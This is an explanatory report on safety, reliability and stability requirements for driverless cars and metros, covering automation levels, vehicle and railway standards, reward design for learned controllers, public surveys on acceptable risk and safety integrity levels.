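# Safety and reliability requirements for driverless transport, and how public expectations shape them

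## What driverless transport is required to do, and the terms used

Driverless transport means vehicles that carry people or goods with no human driving or supervising the driving. It includes driverless metro trains, self-driving taxis that serve part of a city, delivery robots, and lorries on fixed routes. Traffic controllers, a related technology, are programs that set signals, or the speed of some of the cars on a road, to keep the rest moving.

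Societies decide, through laws, regulators and sometimes outrage, how many injuries from driverless transport are tolerable. Engineers cannot work this out from their estimates of how often a brake sensor will fail or how far a camera sees in fog. RoSPA's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a paper from a British accident-prevention charity, gives government the job of defining acceptable risk. It adds that operators have little guidance on how to argue that a service is safe or collect data about incidents and near misses.

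### Who drives, and where

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides most of the vocabulary for road vehicles but imposes no requirements. It sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a human drives, with more or less help. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, within set conditions, and at Level 5 it drives without those limits. The level depends on the role the design gives the human, so someone who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver and is driving negligently.

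When nobody supervises a vehicle, its driving system has to handle faults that a driver would otherwise catch. SAE International gives the example of a bad brake caliper that pulls the car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2 the driver notices the drift and corrects it or switches the feature off, whereas at Level 4 the system has to detect the drift, correct it and continue in a restricted "limp-home" mode until it can stop. Human drivers notice and correct hundreds of small problems like this without thinking about them, and for a driverless vehicle somebody has to write a requirement for each one.

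An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task with no human driving or supervising. SAE International uses the term only for Levels 3 to 5. The driving task consists of steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. Remote workers may still help. For example, when an ADS stops for a large object in its lane, a remote worker can look through the cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the vehicle to proceed, while the ADS still does the driving.

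An ADS below Level 5 works only inside its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Any safety claim applies only to a particular ODD, so a low crash rate on that base would be little evidence of how safe the vehicle would be in a city. The limits of an ODD are also inexact. A Level 3 system that needs clear lane lines may keep driving over a short faded stretch, using a map or the car ahead as a guide, and alert its user only if the fading continues.

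When a trip cannot continue, a Level 4 or 5 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. On a motorway, the vehicle may have to leave the traffic lanes first, though after a worse failure it may have to stop in its current path. The definition covers only the risk of a crash, so a taxi that stops in a busy lane can meet it even if it blocks a fire engine.

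### Safety, reliability and stability

People often run these three requirements together, though a vehicle can meet one and fail another.

Safety means that harms are few and mild. A car is safe in this sense if it brakes in time for a child who runs into the road. If it cannot avoid the collision, slowing from 50 km/h to 10 still makes the harm milder. Vehicle standards set the threshold at *unreasonable risk*, which means risk that people judge unacceptable in its context by the values of their society. This definition makes public values part of otherwise technical standards, but it does not specify who should determine what those values are, or how.

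Reliability means that the service keeps working, and that it fails in a controlled way when something breaks. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) calls the first part availability, which it defines as the capability of a product to provide its function on demand, under given conditions, over its lifetime. SAE International's example of controlled failure is a vehicle that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition. This keeps the passengers safe but delays them, so a taxi that did it every day would lose its customers despite a good safety record.

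Stability means that disturbances die out. If a gust pushes a car towards the edge of its lane, a stable controller steers it back in one smooth correction. An unstable controller overcorrects, so the car swings past the middle and goes further each time. Disturbances can also grow along a line of vehicles. If each car slows by a tenth more than the car ahead, a drop of 2 km/h at the front grows to more than 13 km/h twenty cars back, and somewhere behind them the traffic stops. A line has string stability if the disturbance shrinks, or at least does not grow, as it passes back. A line can lack string stability even when every car holds its own lane and speed well and none comes near a crash.

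### What the engineering standards cover

The main standards for road vehicles differ in the kind of failure they address. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three of the four relevant here.

The functional safety standard ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic parts, including random hardware failures and systematic errors introduced during development. Engineers assign one of four integrity levels, A to D, with D having the most stringent requirements. The standard's vocabulary includes an example of how a fault can go undetected. A system compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault and switches to a safe state. If both sensors go wrong in the same way, the difference between their readings stays small and the system doesn't detect the fault.

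A driverless car could steer towards a cyclist because low sun has washed out the camera image, even if every sensor meets its specification and the software runs as written. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers such hazards, which come from gaps in the specification or from the limits of the sensors and algorithms. It also covers misuse that a maker could reasonably foresee. ISO 26262 covers faults in parts.

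A developer could apply both standards carefully and still lack an overall argument that the vehicle is safe with nobody supervising. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers how to build and judge that argument, called a safety case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The standard covers the vehicle and the infrastructure, services and support processes that safety may depend on, but not a driver's vigilance. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, UL 4600 is a framework into which other standards fit, and most teams will use ISO 26262 or a military equivalent beneath it, though it requires neither. UL describes the requirements in UL 4600 as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

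Machine-learned parts are hard to fit into these requirements because when one fails, there may be no faulty line of code. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers inadequate outputs from a trained model as well as hardware and development errors. It sets out a life cycle for data sets, with requirements, design, verification and maintenance, and gives guidance on metrics, thresholds and retraining a model already in service. Its chapter on deriving safety requirements has a part on supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, but none on learning by trial and error, which is how developers train many experimental driving programs.

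ISO 26262 is in its second edition, from 2018, and ISO has a third in draft. UL 4600 reached its third edition in March 2023. ISO 21448 (2022) and ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) are still in their first editions, and ISO has marked both for revision.

### Controllers that learn

A learned controller is a driving or traffic-control program that acquires its behaviour by training on data or by trial and error, rather than from rules written by a developer. The developer writes the training objective, which is the quantity the controller is trained to maximise or minimise, and any constraints on it.

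In imitation learning, the developer collects recordings of people driving and trains the program to steer and brake much as they did in the same scenes. The training objective is the difference between the program's actions and the person's, which training reduces. The developer does not have to define good driving, but the program picks up the recorded drivers' habits, including bad ones, and small errors can lead it into situations from which no recorded driver had to recover.

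Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, usually in a simulator, where crashes cost nothing. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed around 100 papers that used one such simulator, CARLA. In the standard set-up, the program receives a description of the situation at each time step (camera images, for instance), chooses an action such as steering or braking, and then receives a number, the reward. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, training pushes up the expected value of

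r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty five seconds away carries about 60 per cent of the weight of a penalty now.

That sum must include everything the developer cares about. A reward might add points for progress and subtract them for collisions and jerky steering, and with some point values, progress can outweigh harm. The developer can instead count harm separately, as a cost. Training then maximizes the reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. Since the limit applies to an average over many trips, it does not rule out a very bad trip.

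Researchers generally judge a finished controller by measures other than its training objective. Delavari and colleagues list success rate, collision rate, deviation from the lane and a combined driving score among the most common. An evaluation criterion is such a measure with a threshold attached. A controller can do well on its training objective and badly on an evaluation criterion, or the reverse.

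### From expectation to test

A public expectation goes through several steps before it affects what a learned controller does. A regulator or standards body writes a requirement, engineers choose a quantity they can measure, developers build a training objective around it, and someone judges the result by an evaluation criterion. Part of the original meaning can be lost at each step. "Give cyclists room" is a useful example because hardly anyone disagrees with it.

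For a cyclist, safety means more than not being hit. A car that passes a hand's width away at 50 km/h may put the rider off cycling for good, even if nobody is injured. RoSPA wants safety standards to cover how driverless vehicles interact with cyclists and other vulnerable road users. It also warns that cyclists may misread what a driverless vehicle is about to do.

The writer of a requirement can ask for "a safe distance", which keeps the whole meaning but barely specifies what counts as safe, or can set a number, such as 1.5 metres (an illustrative figure). Anyone can check a number, but the same limit then applies to a lorry at speed and a small car at walking pace, even though the lorry is far more alarming at that distance.

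The engineers must then decide which two points the 1.5 metres is measured between. These could be the wing mirror and the handlebar, or the car body and the rider's elbow. Suppose they choose d, the car sensors' estimate of the smallest gap, in metres, between any part of the car and any part of the rider or bicycle. If the estimates can be off by 20 centimetres, some passes logged at 1.5 metres were really at 1.3.

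A developer who uses reinforcement learning might subtract w × (1.5 − d) points from the reward whenever the gap, d, is less than 1.5 metres. No rule specifies the weight w, but it determines whether the car learns to wait behind the cyclist or squeeze past. Suppose waiting forfeits 10 points of progress and squeezing past leaves a gap of one metre, half a metre too small. Training favours squeezing past if w is 10, because that loses only 5 points, and waiting if w is 30, because squeezing past then loses 15. A developer who instead sets a limit on close passes has to choose how many per thousand to allow, which a regulator could at least discuss. Plain imitation learning does not use the 1.5 metre figure at all, so the car keeps roughly the distance that the recorded drivers kept.

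The test comes last, and an evaluator might require 1,000 simulated overtakes with no gap under 1.5 metres. Even if the controller passes, its true rate could be as high as about 3 close passes in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. If the evaluator counts close passes per mile instead, a controller that never overtakes gets a perfect score, even though traffic queues behind every bicycle. If the only evidence is collision records, it leaves out a cyclist who was frightened but not hit. RoSPA reports that current systems undercount collisions and usually do not capture near misses.

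## Surveys of how much safer than people driverless cars must be

There is no agreed figure for how safe a driverless car should be. Researchers look for one in two ways. In the revealed-preference method, they study the risks people already run and assume that people accept them. By that logic, a driverless car is safe enough if it is as safe as a human driver, since people put up with human drivers every day. In the expressed-preference method, researchers ask people directly. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) used this method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* and concluded that driverless cars should be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

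### From answers to an acceptable death rate

The 499 respondents lived in the Chinese city of Tianjin. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, later reused their answers and describes the questionnaire in detail. Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls, bus stations and similar places, so this was a convenience sample. It was also young, with fewer than 2 per cent of those asked about driverless vehicles aged 60 or over. Each person received one of two questionnaires at random; 239 answered about human-driven vehicles and 260 about driverless ones. This between-subject design stops respondents from adjusting one answer to fit the other, as they might if asked outright whether a machine should be safer than a person.

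Both groups first read statistics on road deaths and injuries. The driverless group also read a description of self-driving vehicles and a statement that these would provide all daily transport in future. Respondents then rated a series of annual risks of death, from 1 in 1,000 people down to 1 in 10 million, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two as acceptance and calculated an acceptance rate for each risk. They also expressed the risks as deaths per vehicle-kilometre, with similar results.

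Acceptance fell as risk rose, roughly in a straight line once the risk was on a logarithmic scale. With X as deaths per person per year and Y as the share of respondents who accept that risk, the fitted lines are

human-driven: Y = −0.079 ln X − 0.535

driverless: Y = −0.072 ln X − 0.539

So with each tenfold cut in risk, about 18 more respondents in every 100 accept the risk from human-driven vehicles, and about 17 more accept it from driverless ones. To find an acceptable risk, the researchers used the lines to calculate the value of X at which half the respondents accept it (Y = 0.5). For human-driven vehicles, ln X is then about −13.1, or roughly 2 deaths per million people a year. For driverless vehicles, it is about −14.4, or roughly 0.5 per million. The first rate is about four times the second, so a driverless vehicle has to be about four times as safe.

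Half is only one possible acceptance rate. The table gives the published results for three, along with the ratios from a repeat of the survey among 549 people in South Korea.

| Share who accept | China, human-driven (deaths per million people a year) | China, driverless (deaths per million people a year) | Ratio, China | Ratio, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.50 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
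| 80% | 0.048 | 0.0075 | 6.4 | 8.7 |

The two lines have different slopes, so the ratio grows with the share of people a regulator wants to satisfy. "Four to five" is a fair summary of the middle of the range. The Chinese figures for 80 per cent are weaker evidence, because both are below 0.1 deaths per million, the smallest risk that anyone rated.

### Three thresholds, and what each one compares

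Liu, Yang and Xu interpreted their results using a scheme from industrial safety that classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. According to a press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), driverless vehicles are unacceptable if they are less safe than human drivers, and tolerable if they are four to five times as safe, which would cut deaths by 75 to 80 per cent. They are broadly acceptable if they carry about a hundredth of the risk of present traffic, roughly the same risk as rail and commercial aviation.

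These thresholds rest on different kinds of evidence. The researchers set the first themselves, and it is hard to dispute. The second is a ratio between two sets of survey answers. The third compares survey answers with actual deaths. Road crashes kill about 17.4 people per 100,000 worldwide each year, about 350 times the rate that half the respondents would accept from driverless vehicles.

Most of that factor of 350 also applies to human-driven vehicles. Half the respondents would accept those only at 2.1 deaths per million or fewer, about one-eightieth of the real rate. The absence of a driver accounts for the remaining factor of about four. People drive even though driving is far more dangerous than they say is acceptable. Liu, Wang and Vincent's explanation is that people must tolerate the extra risk to use cars at all.

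The middle threshold has a related problem. The headline figure means four to five times as safe as human driving would have to be for about half of people to accept it, which is a much stricter demand than four to five times as safe as today's driving. At China's actual death rate of 188 per million, the fitted lines imply that about 14 per cent of respondents would accept human-driven vehicles and 8 per cent would accept driverless ones. Driverless vehicles would need to be between two and three times as safe as that to reach 14 per cent acceptance, and even at four and a half times as safe they would reach only about 19 per cent.

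A simpler check in South Korea loosely supports the headline figure. Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 120 people about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the acceptability of a trip's risk at 4.61, while 137 others who had read about a taxi driver of average safety rated it at 4.62. The self-driving group still reported more fear and dread. The researchers tested no other multiple in this comparison, so people might have found a taxi three times as safe just as acceptable.

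### Why people demand more of a machine

To find out why, the same researchers held safety constant. They asked 292 students at a Chinese university to imagine a ride with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car, each with the average safety of all human drivers. The students who read about the self-driving car reported more fear and dread (6.3 against 4.0 out of 10), less trust (5.4 against 6.4) and lower acceptance of the risk (4.7 against 5.4). In the statistical analysis, lower trust accounted for the drop in acceptance and fear did not. A survey of 273 South Korean students gave the same result. It also asked how willing they were to ride, and for that fear mattered more than trust. Both studies measured trust and acceptance only a few questions apart, so they are better evidence that the two are related than of which causes the other.

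Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, proposed two other causes and tested them in three preregistered studies of 4,566 Americans. One is the better-than-average effect, the tendency of most people to think they are better than most others at everyday tasks, including driving. People who believe they drive far more safely than average see no benefit to themselves in a car that is only slightly safer than average. The other is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person.

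In the first study, 1,745 people from a nationally representative panel used a slider to show how much safer than the average driver a ride-hailing car would have to be before they would take it. Half answered about a self-driving car and half about a human driver. "50 per cent safer" meant half the accidents. Only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 per cent safer. Respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66 per cent, which would make them about three times as safe as average. Those who rated themselves above a given level of safety were much less likely to accept a car at that level, and this self-rating predicted their answers better than age or sex did.

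That question was flawed because it didn't let respondents describe themselves as worse than average. Many people could also have been correct in rating themselves safer than average, because if a small number of terrible drivers cause most crashes, most other drivers are safer than the mean. The second study, with 896 people, therefore used percentiles, since only half of drivers can be in the top half. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76 per cent of American drivers.

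Shariff and colleagues then tried to lower these demands. In their third study, half of the 1,925 online participants read about the better-than-average effect, with driving as one of the examples, before they answered. Their average self-rating was lower, at about the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and they demanded less of a human driver, but their demands of a self-driving car hardly changed. Across the whole study, people wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers, on average, and a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent. Overconfidence is associated with high demands on driverless cars, but this experiment gives little reason to think that reducing it would lower them. The three studies give more support to algorithm aversion, though that term is closer to a name for the difference between the two standards than an explanation of it.

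### Attitudes since driverless taxis arrived

Most of those respondents had never seen a driverless car. American drivers can now ride in one in several cities. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, published in April 2026, draws on a nationally representative survey of about 2,000 drivers a year. Drivers' trust that automation would make a crash less likely fell for Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles between 2019 and 2025, but rose for Level 2, where a human still supervises. The share of drivers worried about malfunction was 81 per cent for Level 5 and 47 per cent for Level 2.

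The Foundation also asked how comfortable people would be with full automation in different kinds of transport. Comfort fell for private cars, rental cars, taxis and buses. It rose only for underground and other trains, which were already the most popular.

The survey draws on a standing panel, so 316 drivers answered in both 2019–20 and 2024–25. Of those who first said they would be most comfortable owning a Level 4 car, 57 per cent later chose a lower level, as did 57 per cent of those who first chose Level 5. The Foundation warns that this small group may not represent the country. Some drivers who first chose a high level were also bound to choose a lower one when asked again, even if overall opinion had not changed. The Foundation suspects that news reports of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes have put people off, but it did not test this in the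 survey.

Opinium polled 2,050 adults in Britain in March 2026 for the launch of the Institute for Driverless Transport (*Public attitudes to driverless cars*, 2026). Given a choice of taxi, 71 per cent preferred a human driver and 8 per cent a driverless car. A third saw no benefit in driverless cars, including half of those aged 65 and over and 18 per cent of those under 35.

None of these questions specified a level of safety, so a respondent who turned down the driverless taxi may have pictured a dangerous one. In December 2024 the consultancy DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people whether they would use a driverless car at several stated levels of safety, according to Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*. The survey compared the car with a competent and careful human driver, the benchmark that the British government had adopted that year. If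 the car was slightly less safe than such a driver, 3.7 per cent would use it. The figure rose to 36.8 per cent if the car was equally safe, 56.5 per cent if it was slightly safer, and about three in four if it was much safer. The largest increase was between slightly less safe and equally safe. About a quarter of respondents did not agree to use even a much safer car, which suggests that they objected to something other than crash risk or did not believe the car would be that safe.

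### How far to trust the answers

These results are hard to reconcile. More than half of the British respondents would use a car slightly safer than a careful driver. Half of those in Tianjin would accept only one several hundred times safer than present traffic, and only one American in nine would ride in a car that avoided 10 per cent of accidents. Nationality may explain some of the difference, but the wording probably explains more, because people in Tianjin were shown numbers of deaths and people in Britain the words "slightly safer". When DG Cities did give a number, in a second survey in February 2025, a 10 per cent cut in deaths and serious injuries nearly doubled support for introducing driverless cars widely, compared with no cut.

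Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between a risk of one in a million and one in ten million, so respondents given a long list of such risks may set their limit near the middle. In South Korea, half of respondents accepted a risk of 1 in 100,000 from human-driven vehicles, which is the exact midpoint of the survey's range on a logarithmic scale. That could be a coincidence, and a survey with a different range would show whether it is. This effect would distort the ratio between the risks accepted from human-driven and driverless vehicles less than it would distort either risk alone, because both groups saw the same list.

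People also tend to underestimate the danger of human driving, which is what they are asked to compare driverless cars with. Suraci reports that 92 per cent of British respondents underestimated how many people are killed or seriously injured on the country's roads. The average guess was 11,402 a year, and the official figure was 29,711. Someone who makes this mistake will take "as safe as a human driver" to mean much safer than human drivers are. Deliberative research, in which people learn about a subject before giving a view, may reduce this problem. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* is a British example.

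People's stated intentions are a poor guide to their behaviour, which Shariff and colleagues list among the limits of their own results. Opinium's results also varied with the question. Only 8 per cent of respondents preferred a driverless taxi, but 29 per cent thought they would probably let a driverless car take them home from an evening out. People asked to choose between two taxis prefer the familiar one, but late at night there may be no other taxi available.

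Experience also changes people's minds. In Project Endeavour, a British trial, about 70 members of the public took part in on-road demonstrations in London. Intertraffic's *Over half in UK not ready for autonomous vehicles* reports that 68.3 per cent of participants thought driverless cars would be safer than human-driven ones before the trials and 83.6 per cent afterwards. But the participants were already willing to get into a driverless car, and presumably nothing went wrong. Most people learn about the technology through the news instead, and Americans' trust in it fell over the same years as robotaxis spread.

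Some surveys ask whether people would ride in a driverless car, while others ask whether they would accept a given death rate from driverless cars. People can decline to ride, but they may still be pedestrians with no say in who or what is driving. Regulators need answers to the second question, but most polls ask the first. According to TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems*, DG Cities found that over half of people in Britain want an independent or government body to oversee the safety of driverless vehicles, and only 30 per cent trust manufacturers to assess themselves.

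For these reasons, a multiple such as "four to five times" would need much more work to become a requirement, and more still to become a training objective. Liu, Wang and Vincent say that their thresholds are not for immediate regulatory use. Whether cars meet a threshold of one death per two million people a year depends on how much people travel as well as on how the cars drive. Engineers would have to convert it into a rate per kilometre, and then into limits on crashes and near misses in particular situations, before a developer could base a reward or penalty on it.

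### The cost of waiting

If a regulator followed the surveys and kept driverless cars off the road until they were several times safer than people, human drivers would go on killing people in the meantime. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a model to estimate those deaths. Its inputs include how widely the cars spread, how they change the amount people travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them.

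RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020, when the cars are 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The cars improve with experience and are about 90 per cent safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on near-perfection and sales start in 2040. People then adopt the cars faster, so the cars account for 80 per cent of all miles after 30 years instead of 40, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every future examined, and in most of them in the short run too.

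The argument depends on the software improving as the cars drive more miles. In the permissive future, wide use supplies those miles, so the cars are nearly perfect five years before the strict regulator allows the first sale. If developers could get the same improvement from simulators and small test fleets, the strict policy would do much less harm. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and states that neither he nor the company influenced the work.

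Critics of early introduction mostly accept the model's arithmetic but dispute its assumptions about how quickly people will adopt the cars. The rate of adoption is an input to the model, so a fatal crash in the first year does not slow sales unless the person running the model assumes that it will. Shariff and colleagues point to what happened around the first deaths involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. Between October 2017 and April 2018, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63 to 73 per cent in polls by the American Automobile Association, and people physically attacked some of the cars. Promising that driverless cars will end road deaths may make people react more strongly when one kills someone. In earlier experiments on betrayal aversion, people awarded higher damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator, because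 the alarm was supposed to protect them.

Kalra concedes much of this. She told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Liu, Wang and Vincent start from the opposite side but also call for a middle ground, because requiring the cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers could deny them the driving experience they need to become that safe. Neither side has measured how much a given crash would reduce adoption, or for how long, and the best policy depends on both.

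A low threshold is also harder to verify, because a smaller advantage over human drivers takes more miles to prove. A regulator who asked for a 10 per cent improvement might not know whether a car had achieved it until a great many people were already riding in it.

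## Driverless metros and numerical failure limits

Railway engineers set limits on how often equipment may fail dangerously and check a design against those limits before the line opens, so they don't have to wait for a crash record. This method has had its longest public trial on driverless metros. Fully automatic operation dates back more than 40 years, according to UITP, the international association for public transport.

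Metros have four main grades of automation (GoA). At GoA 1, a person drives, but equipment brakes the train if it goes too fast or passes a red signal. At GoA 2, according to Railway News' *The Ghost in the Machine*, the train accelerates and brakes by itself, while a driver in the cab closes the doors and starts the train. At GoA 3, nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant travels on board. GoA 4, unattended train operation, needs no staff on the train.

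The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2009) wrote IEC 62267, the safety standard for the top two grades. It covers only the measures needed to make up for the missing driver or attendant, such as a way to notice a passenger caught in a door. It applies only to trains on an exclusive guideway, a track closed to all other traffic.

### The record in Copenhagen and Paris

Paris opened line 14, its first automatic metro line, in 1998, according to the École de Paris du management. Copenhagen's driverless metro followed in 2002. Passengers have since made more than a billion journeys on it, and trains run as little as 95 seconds apart in the rush hour, according to *About the Metro*, published by Metroselskabet, the company responsible for the network.

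Copenhagen's metro trains run at fixed intervals instead of to a timetable, so the metro company, Metroselskabet, measures reliability by counting departures. According to its *Operational stability of the Copenhagen Metro* (2025), staff compare the number of trains that left all stations in each three-minute period of the day with the number that should have left. The result for 2025 was 99.3 per cent overall and 99 per cent in the rush hour. For 2014, the operator, Metro Service, reported a lower overall figure of 98.7 per cent.

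If departures were spread evenly, the missing 0.7 per cent could mean ten minutes without trains every day or a complete shutdown of two and a half days in a year. Passengers would judge those very differently. The count also leaves out planned track work, so a line on a reduced service can still score 100 per cent. A yearly average hides bad months. In January 2026, signal failures, train faults and the weather cut the figure for the two older lines to 98.4 per cent, and to 97 per cent in the rush hour, according to Metroselskabet's *Board meeting*.

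None of these figures measures safety. A metro could reach 99 per cent in a year with a fatal collision.

### Three principles for acceptable risk

To set a limit on dangerous failures, a railway first needs a level of risk it can defend. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand describe three commonly used principles for choosing that level.

Britain's safety regulator established the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It has the same three zones as the scheme applied to the Tianjin survey. In the middle zone, between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, the operator must keep looking for further reductions and compare the cost of each with the deaths it would prevent. For example, better door sensors that prevented 0.01 deaths a year for 30 years would prevent 0.3 deaths in total. At 25 million kroner per death prevented, a figure Haugen and Rausand give for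 Norwegian transport, the sensors would be worth buying for up to 7.5 million kroner. If the risk is close to the unacceptable zone, the British regulator multiplies the value per death prevented by ten, which would raise the maximum price to 75 million.

The French principle of *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "globally at least as good", requires a new system to carry no more risk overall than any equivalent existing one. A lower risk from one hazard can offset a higher risk from another, so a driverless line could have more passengers walking in tunnels if it had sufficiently fewer collisions.

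Germany applies the principle of minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), which takes as its baseline the people least likely to die from technology of any kind, including transport, machines and sport. In developed countries these are children aged 5 to 15, whose risk MEM sets at 200 deaths per million a year. A new transport system may add at most 10 deaths per million a year to that.

The three principles can set different limits. If an existing metro kills 2 passengers per million a year, MEM would allow its replacement to kill 10, while GAMAB would allow no increase. ALARP might require a reduction if one were cheap enough. MEM's limit is also looser than the rail-like risk that people in Tianjin wanted from driverless cars. The survey's fitted line implies that only about 29 per cent of them would accept 10 deaths per million.

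### From a yearly risk to failures per hour

The European railway standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 use a tolerable hazard rate, the highest acceptable frequency of a dangerous condition, such as a train passing the point where it had to stop. The railway authority sets these rates and the supplier divides them among the system's functions, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*. Each electronic function then gets a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, which determines how rigorously its makers must develop and check it.

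| Level | Tolerable hazard rate, per hour and function | Average time between failures, running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 114,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

A simplified calculation shows how a yearly limit leads to one of these levels:

tolerable hazard rate = R ÷ (T × n × p)

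Here R is the yearly limit on a passenger's risk of death, T the hours the passenger travels in a year, n the number of hazards that share the limit equally, and p the chance that a given passenger on the train dies if the hazard occurs. For a commuter who travels 500 hours a year, MEM's limit of 10⁻⁵ divided among ten hazards allows each hazard to contribute at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of travel.

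If a passenger on board has a one in four chance of dying when a train runs past its stopping point, the tolerable rate for that hazard is 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the failure of either of two functions could cause the overrun, each is allowed half that rate, 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, and both need SIL 4. When a door opens between stations, only the people leaning on it are in much danger. If a passenger's chance of dying is therefore one in 40, the tolerable rate is 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which falls in the SIL 3 band.

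The Copenhagen metro has a similar allocation, with SIL 4 for speed control and for the interlocking, which stops staff or software from setting conflicting routes, and SIL 3 for door management. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) give these levels in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, citing a 2001 paper by Peter Wigger.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If an engineer sets p for the door at one in 400, the same door needs only SIL 2. In *Is it safe enough?*, van Veen (2014) criticises the risk matrix for the same reason. Many railways use this grid of probability against severity, and its users choose the values along the edges. According to Global Railway Review, European rules limit that freedom by setting maximum failure rates for technical failures with critical or catastrophic consequences.

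Engineers can estimate how often a relay will wear out, but nobody can calculate how often an undiscovered programming error will cause a failure. For design errors, a SIL therefore prescribes development methods that experts judge will bring the error rate down to about the level in the table. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, checked that judgement against experience. He estimated from public data that SIL 4 signalling equipment had run for 710 million hours without causing an accident. Cautiously assuming one accident, he calculated a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

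Most dangerous failures don't end in an accident. In Britain, trains passed red signals in potentially dangerous circumstances about 500 times for every accident that resulted. Short assumed a similar ratio for signalling, between 100 and 1,000 dangerous failures per accident. That gave 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the range for SIL 2. He blamed this result on missing figures for metros and several other kinds of equipment. When he filled some of the gaps with plausible guesses, he got 10⁻⁸, the edge of SIL 4. The accident record is very good, but the failure rate that the standards specify remains unconfirmed.

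### Why the driving program need not be SIL 4

Driverless metros divide control of the train between two systems. Automatic train protection (ATP) keeps trains apart and within the speed limit. It receives the position of the point that the train must not pass, perhaps a short way behind the train in front, and works out the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. If the train exceeds that speed, ATP applies the brakes. With d metres left, a guaranteed deceleration of a, and a delay of t seconds before the brakes act, the speed v must satisfy

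vt + v²/2a ≤ d

At 200 metres, with a deceleration of 0.8 metres per second squared and a two-second delay, the limit is about 59 km/h.

Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train below that limit. It controls acceleration, coasting and braking so that the train arrives on time, stops at the right place and runs smoothly. If a faulty ATO commanded 80 km/h in the example, ATP would stop the train. Passengers would be late and perhaps shaken, but their train would not hit the one in front. The safety case for separation can therefore rely on ATP, and ATO can have a lower integrity level, provided that it cannot override ATP or corrupt the data ATP uses.

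This gives a developer unusual freedom in designing the reward for a learned controller. The reward can be based on punctuality, energy use and comfort. It doesn't need a collision penalty, so nobody has to guess how large that penalty should be. A penalty for triggering ATP would still be sensible, because emergency braking makes trains late.

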